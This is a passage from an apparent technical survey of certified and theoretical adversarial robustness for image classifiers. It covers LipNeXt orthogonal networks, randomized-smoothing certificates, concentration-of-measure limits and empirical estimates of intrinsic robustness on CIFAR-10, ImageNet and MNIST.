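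It is hard to find a small $K$ that provably holds. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is always a valid bound, but it can be far too large. For example, one layer might double horizontal distances and halve vertical ones, and the next might do the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. With ten layers that each have a constant of 2, the product is 1,024, and a margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of only 0.0003.

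Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. Multiplying lists of numbers by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects them and preserves the distance between any two. Each such layer has a constant of 1, and so does any chain of them. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a large image classifier this way. They updated each matrix by multiplying it by another that is very nearly orthogonal, because an ordinary training step would make the matrices slightly non-orthogonal. Once per pass through the training data, they corrected the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

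The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them. Removing the shifts reduced its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

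### LipNeXt on four datasets

Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pictures. These are the results at an l2 budget of 36/255, without generated training images:

| Dataset | Classes | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 86% |
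| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 72% |

For a budget of 1, they trained a separate ImageNet network, also with 2 billion parameters. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%, and its certified accuracy was 22.4%, up from 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison.

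CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give the most controlled comparison, because image size, number of training images and network size are the same. Certified accuracy is 29 points lower on CIFAR-100, but clean accuracy is also 28 points lower. Most of the gap in certified accuracy therefore comes from the harder classification task, with ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class.

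The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because model size, number of classes and picture size all change together. LipNeXt certifies a larger share of images on ImageNet than on Tiny-ImageNet, despite ImageNet having five times as many classes. Its ImageNet network is eight times as large, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network, shows the same pattern with networks of nearly equal size. BRONet certifies 29.0% of images on Tiny-ImageNet with 75 million parameters and 37.6% on ImageNet with 86 million. ImageNet also has larger pictures and about 13 times as many training images.

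The same l2 budget is an easier test on ImageNet than on a dataset of 32 by 32 pictures, because ImageNet pictures are larger. Suppose each pixel of a 32 by 32 picture becomes a 7 by 7 block, making a 224 by 224 picture. Any change to the small picture now appears in 49 times as many values, so its l2 size is seven times as large. A budget of 36/255 on the large picture therefore allows only as much of this kind of change as a budget of about 5/255 on the small one.

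Larger networks helped most when there were many training images. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 108/255, the network with 256 million parameters reached 43.3%, while a version with 64 million reached 45.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops in accuracy to overfitting on small datasets. Data can also matter more than size. With generated training images, BRONet reached 40.7% on ImageNet at a budget of 36/255, half a point below a LipNeXt network 23 times as large.

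### Randomized smoothing

The second method works with any classifier, whatever its Lipschitz constant. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value changes independently by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. This procedure defines a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier rather than to the original network.

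The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise typically changes a pixel value by about 127 on the 0 to 255 scale, and its l2 size on a 224 by 224 colour picture is about 194. The certificates cover attacks of l2 size about 1. An attack that small barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much.

Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much the vote can change. Suppose the network labels a noisy copy of picture $x$ "cat" with probability $p > 1/2$, and an attacker then adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$.

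1. The proof assumes nothing about which noisy copies get the label "cat", so it has to consider the worst arrangement that is consistent with $p$.
2. In the worst arrangement, all the copies with other labels lie as far as possible in the direction of $\delta$, because moving that way makes them more likely. A flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ separates them from the "cat" copies.
3. Only the part of the noise along $\delta$ now matters, and it follows a one-dimensional bell curve. The boundary lies at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies.
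4. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as the attacker does not cross this boundary.

The safe radius is therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If the tester also knows an upper limit $p_B$ on the probability of the second most likely label, a more general formula can give a larger radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

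For a neural network, nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 98,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least about 0.9786. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9786)$ is about 2.03, the certified radius is 1.01. If the network labels only 90,000 copies "cat", the radius falls to about 0.63.

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. At the usual confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the sample was unusually favourable. Hu and colleagues consider even this risk unacceptable in security-critical uses. A LipNeXt certificate avoids this risk because it has no sampling error.

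Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the tester can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$, because a small fraction of the copies it didn't sample might get another label. More noise raises this limit but makes pictures harder to classify. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5. At a budget of 1, their best choice was $\sigma = 0.5, which gave 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy.

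The two methods are closely related because both rely on a small Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt gets it from the design of its layers, while smoothing does so by averaging over noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the result that $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ always has a Lipschitz constant of 1, where $p(x)$ is the probability of a given label for noisy copies of $x$.

### The best smoothing results on ImageNet

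A smoothed classifier works well only if its network can recognise very noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on such pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead cleaned up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The radius formula still applies, because it holds however the noisy picture is turned into a label.

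Diffusion models usually remove noise in many small steps, but this method estimates the clean image in a single step. This is faster and also made the classifier more accurate. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the extra steps add fresh noise and destroy information about the original image.

The table compares four results at an l2 budget of 1. The last two methods train networks to cope with noise or with the errors that denoising leaves behind. They come from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

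| Work | Certified on CIFAR-10 | Certified on ImageNet | ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 22% | 37% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 32.1% | 54.3% | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 39.2% | 51.2% | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 46.6% | 64% | 100 |

The 64% is the highest figure, but its sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 73%. The best competing method in the same paper scored 59%, a difference of five images. Even if the two methods disagreed on only those five, chance alone would favor the same method on all five one time in 16. The 54.3% from 2022 has a much narrower interval, about three points each way.

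The classifier behind the denoiser also affects the score. Lei and colleagues ran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier and got only 41.4%. At a budget of 1, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports 52.4% for a run with the original type of classifier and 48.0% for its own method, which chooses a noise level for each picture. At a budget of 2, its own method scored 17.0%, while the fixed noise level of 0.5 certified nothing.

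All four methods in the table certify more images on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, whereas LipNeXt certifies fewer at 36/255. Picture size is a likely reason. By the enlargement argument above, an attacker with a budget of 1 can alter a 32 by 32 picture seven times as strongly as a 224 by 224 one. This difference outweighs the difficulty of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At 36/255, the budget is small on both datasets, and the number of classes matters more.

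At a budget of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, and smoothing with a denoiser certifies more than twice as many. Smoothing benefits from a classifier trained on additional data, and it takes far more computation. LipNeXt needs one forward pass per image, while smoothing usually needs 10,000 to 100,000. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. This is why most tests use at most 1,000 images.

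Two methods from 2026 need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a check that takes one forward pass. They prove a limit on how often, on average, the check will approve a label that an attack has changed, but this is not a proof about any particular picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy forward passes with a formula that treats part of the network as linear near the picture. Its confidence interval covers the sampling error but not the error of this approximation, so its scores do not belong in the same ranking as standard smoothing certificates.

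### Why l2 certificates and l-infinity attack scores don't combine

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.2% for an l2 budget of 36/255. Because these scores are for different networks and different perturbation budgets, the gap of about two points does not show how close proof has come to the best attack result, and it does not count the undecided images of either network.

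Neither budget covers every change that the other allows, so a proof for one leaves part of the other unproved. A certificate for one norm can be converted to the other, but the budget it then covers is small. If a picture has $n$ values, an l2 certificate of radius $r$ also covers an l-infinity budget of $r/\sqrt{n}$. LipNeXt's l2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers an l-infinity budget of about 0.65/255, which is less than one step in each value. Covering the customary 8/255 would take an l2 radius of 1.74, 12 times LipNeXt's. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, covering the customary 4/255 would take an l2 radius of about 6.1. The largest radius that Hedayatnia and colleagues report is 3, at which they certify 29% of their 100 test images.

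## Is there a limit that no classifier can pass?

Attacks and certificates each test one classifier, so a low score doesn't show whether another classifier would do better. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced the term intrinsic robustness for the highest robust accuracy that any classifier in a stated class could reach on a given data distribution. They estimated it for several image datasets. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so exact results mostly concern simulated data, such as points from a Gaussian distribution or the surface of a sphere.

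### Why most points lie near an error

The usual argument for a limit has four steps:

1. A classifier mislabels some set of inputs, called its error region. Suppose a new input falls in this region with probability 1%.
2. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set that is not very small. This is known as concentration of measure.
3. Most inputs therefore lie close to the error region, including most of those that the classifier labels correctly.
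4. An attacker who can move an input that far can push it into the error region.

Nothing in these steps depends on how the classifier works or how anyone trained it.

An adversarial example here is an altered input that the classifier labels incorrectly, judged by the altered input's own true class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish this definition from two others. One requires only that the classifier's answer changes, and the other compares the answer with the original input's label, as robust accuracy does. All three definitions nearly agree when the classifier is accurate and small changes preserve the true class, but they can give different results on simulated data.

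### The Gaussian case

Suppose each input is a list of $n$ independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier errs exactly when the first number exceeds 2.33. The errors then fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, with probability 1%. A point lies within distance $e$ of this half-space exactly when its first number exceeds $2.33 - e$, whatever its other numbers are. For a half-space of errors with probability $a$, the share of points within $e$ of an error is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(a)+e)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below $z$.

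Borell, and separately Sudakov and Tsirelson, proved in the 1970s that no other error region of the same probability has fewer points near it. Every classifier with error probability $a$ therefore satisfies

$$P(\text{within } e \text{ of an error}) \;\ge\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(a)+e\right)$$

| Error rate | Within 1 of an error | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at least 9% | 37% | 75% | 99.6% |
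| 0.1% | at least 1.8% | 14% | 46% | 97% |
| 0.0001% | at least 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 60% |

The formula doesn't contain the dimension $n$, but as $n$ grows, these distances become smaller relative to the length of a typical point, which is $\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical point has length about 55, and a distance of 3 is about 5% of that. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values, the same distance is 0.8% of the length.

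If each value has a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, all the distances shrink to a quarter. At the usual CIFAR-10 l2 budget of 0.5, a classifier with a 1% error rate could have a robust accuracy of at most 63%. Pictures from such a distribution would look like static, because neighbouring pixel values would be unrelated, so this limit does not apply to photographs.

Reducing the error rate raises the limit, but slowly. To keep 75% of points more than 3 away from any error, a classifier would need an error rate of about 0.012%, roughly 80 times lower than 1%.

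### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested whether trained networks come close to such a limit. They sampled points evenly from two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The task was to tell which sphere a point came from. A simple rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 solves it perfectly.

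Their theorem limits the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. For a classifier with accuracy $p$ on that sphere, the limit is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Among error regions of a given size, a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, has the largest average distance from a random point on the sphere. In $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore starts 0.104 above the equator. Most points lie near the equator, so the average distance to the cap is also about 0.104. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only roughly doubles this limit, to 0.21.

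Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million new ones. They then ran projected gradient descent from points on the inner sphere, keeping each point on that sphere so that its true class never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

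The team also trained 60 networks, covering three designs and five training-set sizes, with four random starts for each combination. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed the same pattern as a much simpler one. On this dataset, only a lower error rate could make the networks much more robust. The attack found no errors in tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, which suggests that the errors arise only in high dimensions.

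The simplest network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still be wrong near most points. It rotates the input, squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds the results. If the total is below 1, it assigns the point to the inner sphere. The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients fell outside this range, but the network made no errors in 20 million random tests. This is because each squared coordinate of a random point is small, so the coefficients average out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the coordinates with the worst coefficients.

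With an unlimited supply of new training points, all 500 coefficients fell within the right range and the network had no adversarial examples. But when Gilmer and colleagues started from correct coefficients and continued training, adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps. Ordinary training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

### Lévy families

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any distribution that is concentrated enough. For a set $E$, let $\mu(E)$ be its probability and $E_b$ the set of all points within distance $b$ of it. They use the concentration function

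$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(E_b) : \mu(E) \ge 1/2\}$$

The concentration function $\alpha(b)$ is the largest share of points that can lie farther than $b$ from a set with at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate exceeds $\alpha(b)$, more than half of all points lie within $b$ of an error.

Suppose that at least half of all points are safe, meaning farther than $b$ from every error. By the definition of $\alpha$, all but a share $\alpha(b)$ of points then lie within $b$ of a safe point. The error region is larger than that share, so at least one error lies within $b$ of a safe point, which contradicts the definition of safe. More than half of the points therefore lie within $b$ of an error. Applying the definition of $\alpha$ to these points shows that all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of points lie within $b + b_2$ of an error.

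A normal Lévy family is a sequence of distributions, one for each dimension $n$, in which concentration becomes stronger at a fixed rate:

$$\alpha_n(b) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants, and distances are scaled so that typical points stay about 1 apart. If the error rate is $a$, at least half of all points lie within about $\sqrt{\ln(k_1/a)/(k_2 n)}$ of an error. This distance falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as on the sphere. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many such families, including suitably scaled Gaussians and points spread evenly on a sphere or in a cube.

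Their list also covers any distribution of $n$ independent features when distance is the number of features that differ. If the classifier's error rate is $a$, an attacker who can change $b$ features can cause errors on at least a fraction $1 - e^{-b^2/n}/a$ of inputs. With 784 features, as in an MNIST digit, and a 1% error rate, changing 65 features (about 8%) is enough to cause errors on at least half of all inputs. With 150,528 features, changing about 0.6% of them is enough. Real pixels are far from independent, so these figures apply only to the simulated case.

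*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits on robustness for images from a smooth generative model, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. If the numbers are Gaussian, most lists are close to another list whose picture the classifier labels differently. Since the model is smooth, the two pictures are close as well.

### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

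On the two spheres, a classifier that makes no errors leaves nothing for an attacker to find on their surfaces. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has the label +1 or −1 with equal probability and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, for instance 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
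- Each of $d$ weak features comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

When $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move all the weak features towards the wrong label. This shifts the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the sign of the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1 before the attack, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

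No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that they would have under the other label. Consider the inputs on which the strong feature and the weak features indicate different labels:

- Without an attack, these are 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right.
- Under the attack, they are 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right.

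A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of unaltered inputs, so it can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of the disputed inputs. Under attack, following the strong feature therefore gives the right answer on at most a fifth of 95% of inputs, or 19%.

For the general proof, let $v$ be the share of disputed inputs on which the classifier follows the strong feature, and $u$ the share of undisputed inputs on which it contradicts both kinds of features. Its clean error rate is $pu + (1-p)v$, and its robust accuracy under this attack is $pv + (1-p)u$. Since $p$ is at least a half, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

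$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

| Clean accuracy | Disputed inputs decided by the strong feature | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | up to 100% | at most 95% |
| 96% | up to 80% | at most 76% |
| 98% | up to 40% | at most 38% |
| 99% | up to 20% | at most 19% |

More training data would not help, because the proof covers classifiers that make perfect use of the whole distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with slightly larger $\eta$, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. Adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy on real images too, but that loss may have other causes.

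### What if a classifier makes no errors?

A perfect classifier has no error region, so the four-step argument does not apply to it. Gilmer and colleagues' simplest network became perfect when trained on unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres. But even on this easy task, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point fails on the outer sphere, because random points there are about 1.84 from each other but only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere.

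Even a perfect classifier can change its answer when an input moves slightly. Suppose it divides a standard Gaussian distribution into ten equally likely classes. The points outside any one class have a probability of 90%, so at least $\Phi(1.28+1)$, or 98.9%, of all points lie within distance 1 of them. At most 1.1% of all points are therefore in that class and more than 1 away from every other class. Across all ten classes, that is at most about 11%. The rest, at least about 89%, can get a new label by moving a distance of 1, even in 3,072 dimensions.

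But if the classifier is perfect, the new label is correct. Many points lie near a border because the true classes touch, and a robust score that counts every change of label as a failure would count these correct labels as errors. The result matters for images only if a person would still see the original class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also discuss a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that covers perfect classifiers for points in a cube, if no class is too densely packed.

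### What if the data have a different distribution?

People recognise natural images despite small changes, so a fairly robust classifier for them evidently exists. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a robust classifier exists, most of at least one class must lie in a tiny part of the input space. They call this "concentration", but it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation.

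An input is safe at an l2 budget $\epsilon$ only if it lies at least $\epsilon$ inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies in a thin layer along its border. Pal and colleagues scale the input space to a ball of radius 1 and show that the safe part of a region makes up at most a fraction $e^{-n\epsilon}$ of its volume, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 0.1, this bound is about $10^{-133}$.

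A robust classifier exists if the classes are localised and also well separated. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples on a sphere, class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 from a fixed point, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. The distances of class 1 from that point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so an attacker who can move each input by at most 0.01 can push only a tenth of the class across the border. In high dimensions, nearly all of class 2 lies far from the fixed point, near the equator. The earlier impossibility theorem for the sphere still holds, but its limit depends on the highest density of class 1, which is unbounded here, so the theorem does not rule out a robust classifier.

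Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, give a simpler sufficient condition. If any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than $r$, because the changed input is still closer to its own class than to any other. The rule requires complete knowledge of where the classes lie, which a training set doesn't provide.

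Yang and colleagues point out that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues fails this condition because its bell curves overlap. The budget is also large. Changing each of 10,000 weak features by 0.06 gives a change with an l2 size of 6, which equals the distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features. With a budget of 0.01 per feature, the average of the weak features would still give the right label 97.7% of the time.

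*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also objects that the attacked inputs are not proper adversarial examples. In the case with 10,000 weak features, the odds are typically about three million to one that an attacked input with the right strong feature belongs to the other class, so the classifier's "wrong" answer is the best guess. The theorem is a useful model of images only if the strong feature is what people see and the weak ones are patterns they ignore. Tsipras and colleagues suggest something similar when they note that models may beat people on some benchmarks by using brittle features.

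Later theory narrows down when the conflict arises. Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that a classifier can be nearly optimal on both measures when the data have a low-dimensional structure, according to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026). In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Morris, Murray and Stinson studied two-class problems in which the classifier's boundary may take any shape. They proved that the boundary of a robust classifier lies within a distance of order $\epsilon$ or $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the most accurate classifier's boundary, depending on how regular that boundary is, so for a fixed distribution a small budget moves the boundary only slightly.

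None of these existence results gives a practical way to train the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but no algorithm from a broad class can find it efficiently. It also says that the sphere bound alone is unlikely to explain adversarial examples in practice.

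### Where do real classifiers make errors?

The general limits allow an error region of any shape, including shapes that no sensible training method would produce. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) consider two equally likely Gaussian classes on either side of a flat boundary. They prove that the error region with the fewest points near it is a half-space, which for a small error rate lies far out on one side. A classifier with this error region would mislabel the most extreme members of one class and get everything near the boundary right, whereas real classifiers tend to make their mistakes near the boundary.

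The difference can be large. Suppose the centre of each class lies 3 standard deviations from the boundary and the error rate is 1%:

| Distance an attacker can move a point | Points within reach of an error, errors far from the boundary | Points within reach of an error, errors in a strip along the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 24% | 37% |
| 3 | 41% | 75% |

At a distance of 3, the general limit on robust accuracy is 59%, but a classifier with its errors along the boundary reaches only 25%. The limit is valid but too high to predict what a trained classifier will achieve.

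On the two spheres, trained networks came close to the general limit, but on MNIST Gilmer and colleagues found a wide gap between the networks and the limit. They constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of only 1.3 to the nearest error that an attack could find. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a 1.4% error rate and an average distance of 5.0. It was much more robust despite its higher error rate, so on real digits the error rate alone does not determine robustness.

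## What do the limits amount to for real image datasets?

The limits in the previous section depend on the probability distribution of the inputs. For photographs, researchers have only samples from it, such as the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.

Estimating the limit directly from a sample of pictures makes it look too generous. The limit depends on the error region with the fewest pictures near it, out of all regions that contain, say, 1% of pictures. Suppose the chosen region consists of exactly 600 CIFAR-10 pictures. Hardly any other pictures lie within 8/255 of them, so an attacker seems to gain almost nothing. But this region would contain practically no new pictures, so it can't be the error region of a classifier that gets 1% of new pictures wrong.

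### Searching for the best error region

Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided this trap in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by allowing only regions of a simple shape, for which counts on a large sample carry over to new pictures. (When they tried regions defined by a neural network, the counts on training and test pictures differed widely.) For l-infinity budgets, they place a number of boxes in the space of pictures and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. An attacker can reach this region from any point within $\epsilon$ of a box's edge. Their search for good boxes has five steps:

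1. For each training picture, measure the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour. A short distance means that the picture lies in a dense part of the dataset.
2. Keep the densest share of pictures and sort them into clusters.
3. Put a box around each cluster.
4. Adjust the share kept in step 2 until the region outside the boxes contains at least the required fraction of pictures, with as few others as possible within the attacker's reach.
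5. Count on separate test pictures how many lie in the region and how many lie in it or within $\epsilon$ of it.

On CIFAR-10, with a required error rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, the best region contained 5.9% of test pictures, and 18.1% lay in it or within that budget of it. A classifier that misclassified exactly the pictures in that region would have a robust accuracy of 81.9%. Mahloujifar and colleagues also ran the search with error rates close to those of the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the estimated robust accuracy was 91.7%, and the network scored 89.3%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimate was 70.8%, and the network scored 47.0%.

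The estimate provably converges to the true value as the number of boxes and the sample size grow together. The proof requires at least $T^4$ samples for $T$ boxes and assumes that the search finds the best boxes each time. The CIFAR-10 result used 40 boxes, for which $T^4$ is 2.56 million, over 40 times the size of the dataset. The search also overfitted. The region and its surroundings covered 13.7% of training images but 18.1% of test images.

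These estimates are easy to misread as ceilings. A search can miss better regions, so any region it finds shows that the limit is at least that high, not that no classifier can do better. If $\alpha$ is the required error rate, then, apart from sampling error,

$$1 - \text{share of pictures within } \epsilon \text{ of the region found} \;\le\; \text{intrinsic robustness} \;\le\; 1-\alpha$$

The right-hand side holds because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

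### Half-spaces give a much higher estimate

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space contains every picture $x$ for which a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x + b$, is at most zero. An attacker who can change each value by $\epsilon$ can change the sum by at most $\epsilon$ times the total size of the weights, written $\|w\|_1$. The pictures in the region or within reach of it are therefore exactly those with

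$$w \cdot x + b \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

A half-space is good if its weighted sum varies a lot between pictures compared with $\|w\|_1$. Prescott and colleagues start from the principal components of the dataset, the directions in which its pictures vary most. They raise the weights of each component to various powers, choose $b$ so that the half-space contains the required share of pictures, and keep the candidate with the fewest pictures within reach.

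They first tested the search on simulated data, for which the right answer is known. They drew 30,000 points from a standard Gaussian distribution with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and let the attacker change each value by up to one standard deviation. If a region contains half of all points, at least 84.13% of points must be in it or within the attacker's reach of it. The half-space search gave 84.18%, while the search with boxes gave 100% every time. If the region contains 5% of points, the true minimum is 25.95%. The half-space search gave 26.37% and the box search 89.75%. Half-spaces are the best regions for Gaussian data, so this is the easiest possible test for them and doesn't prove that they are also best for photographs.

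For photographs, the two-sided inequality provides a check that doesn't depend on the Gaussian case. The table gives the estimated limits from both searches in the l-infinity norm. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Required error rate | Estimate from boxes | Estimate from half-spaces | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 92.8% | 98.3% | 99% |
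| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 89.8% | 94.4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 81.9% | 93.7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 71.2% | 92.7% | 95% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the limit must lie between about 93.7% and 95%, so even a perfect search could raise the estimate by only 1.3 points, whereas the estimate from boxes was about 12 points too low. Concentration of measure alone can therefore force a classifier with a 5% error rate to lose at most about one more point under attack, but the network of Mądry and colleagues lost about 40.

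Part of this result comes from the norm rather than from the pictures. For example, the pictures could be static, in which every pixel value varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Prescott and colleagues prove that the best error region for such data in the l-infinity norm depends on a single pixel value, such as the region of all pictures whose first value is unusually high. A change of 8/255 is an eighth of a standard deviation, so a region with 5% of the pictures grows to only 6.4%, almost the same as on CIFAR-10.

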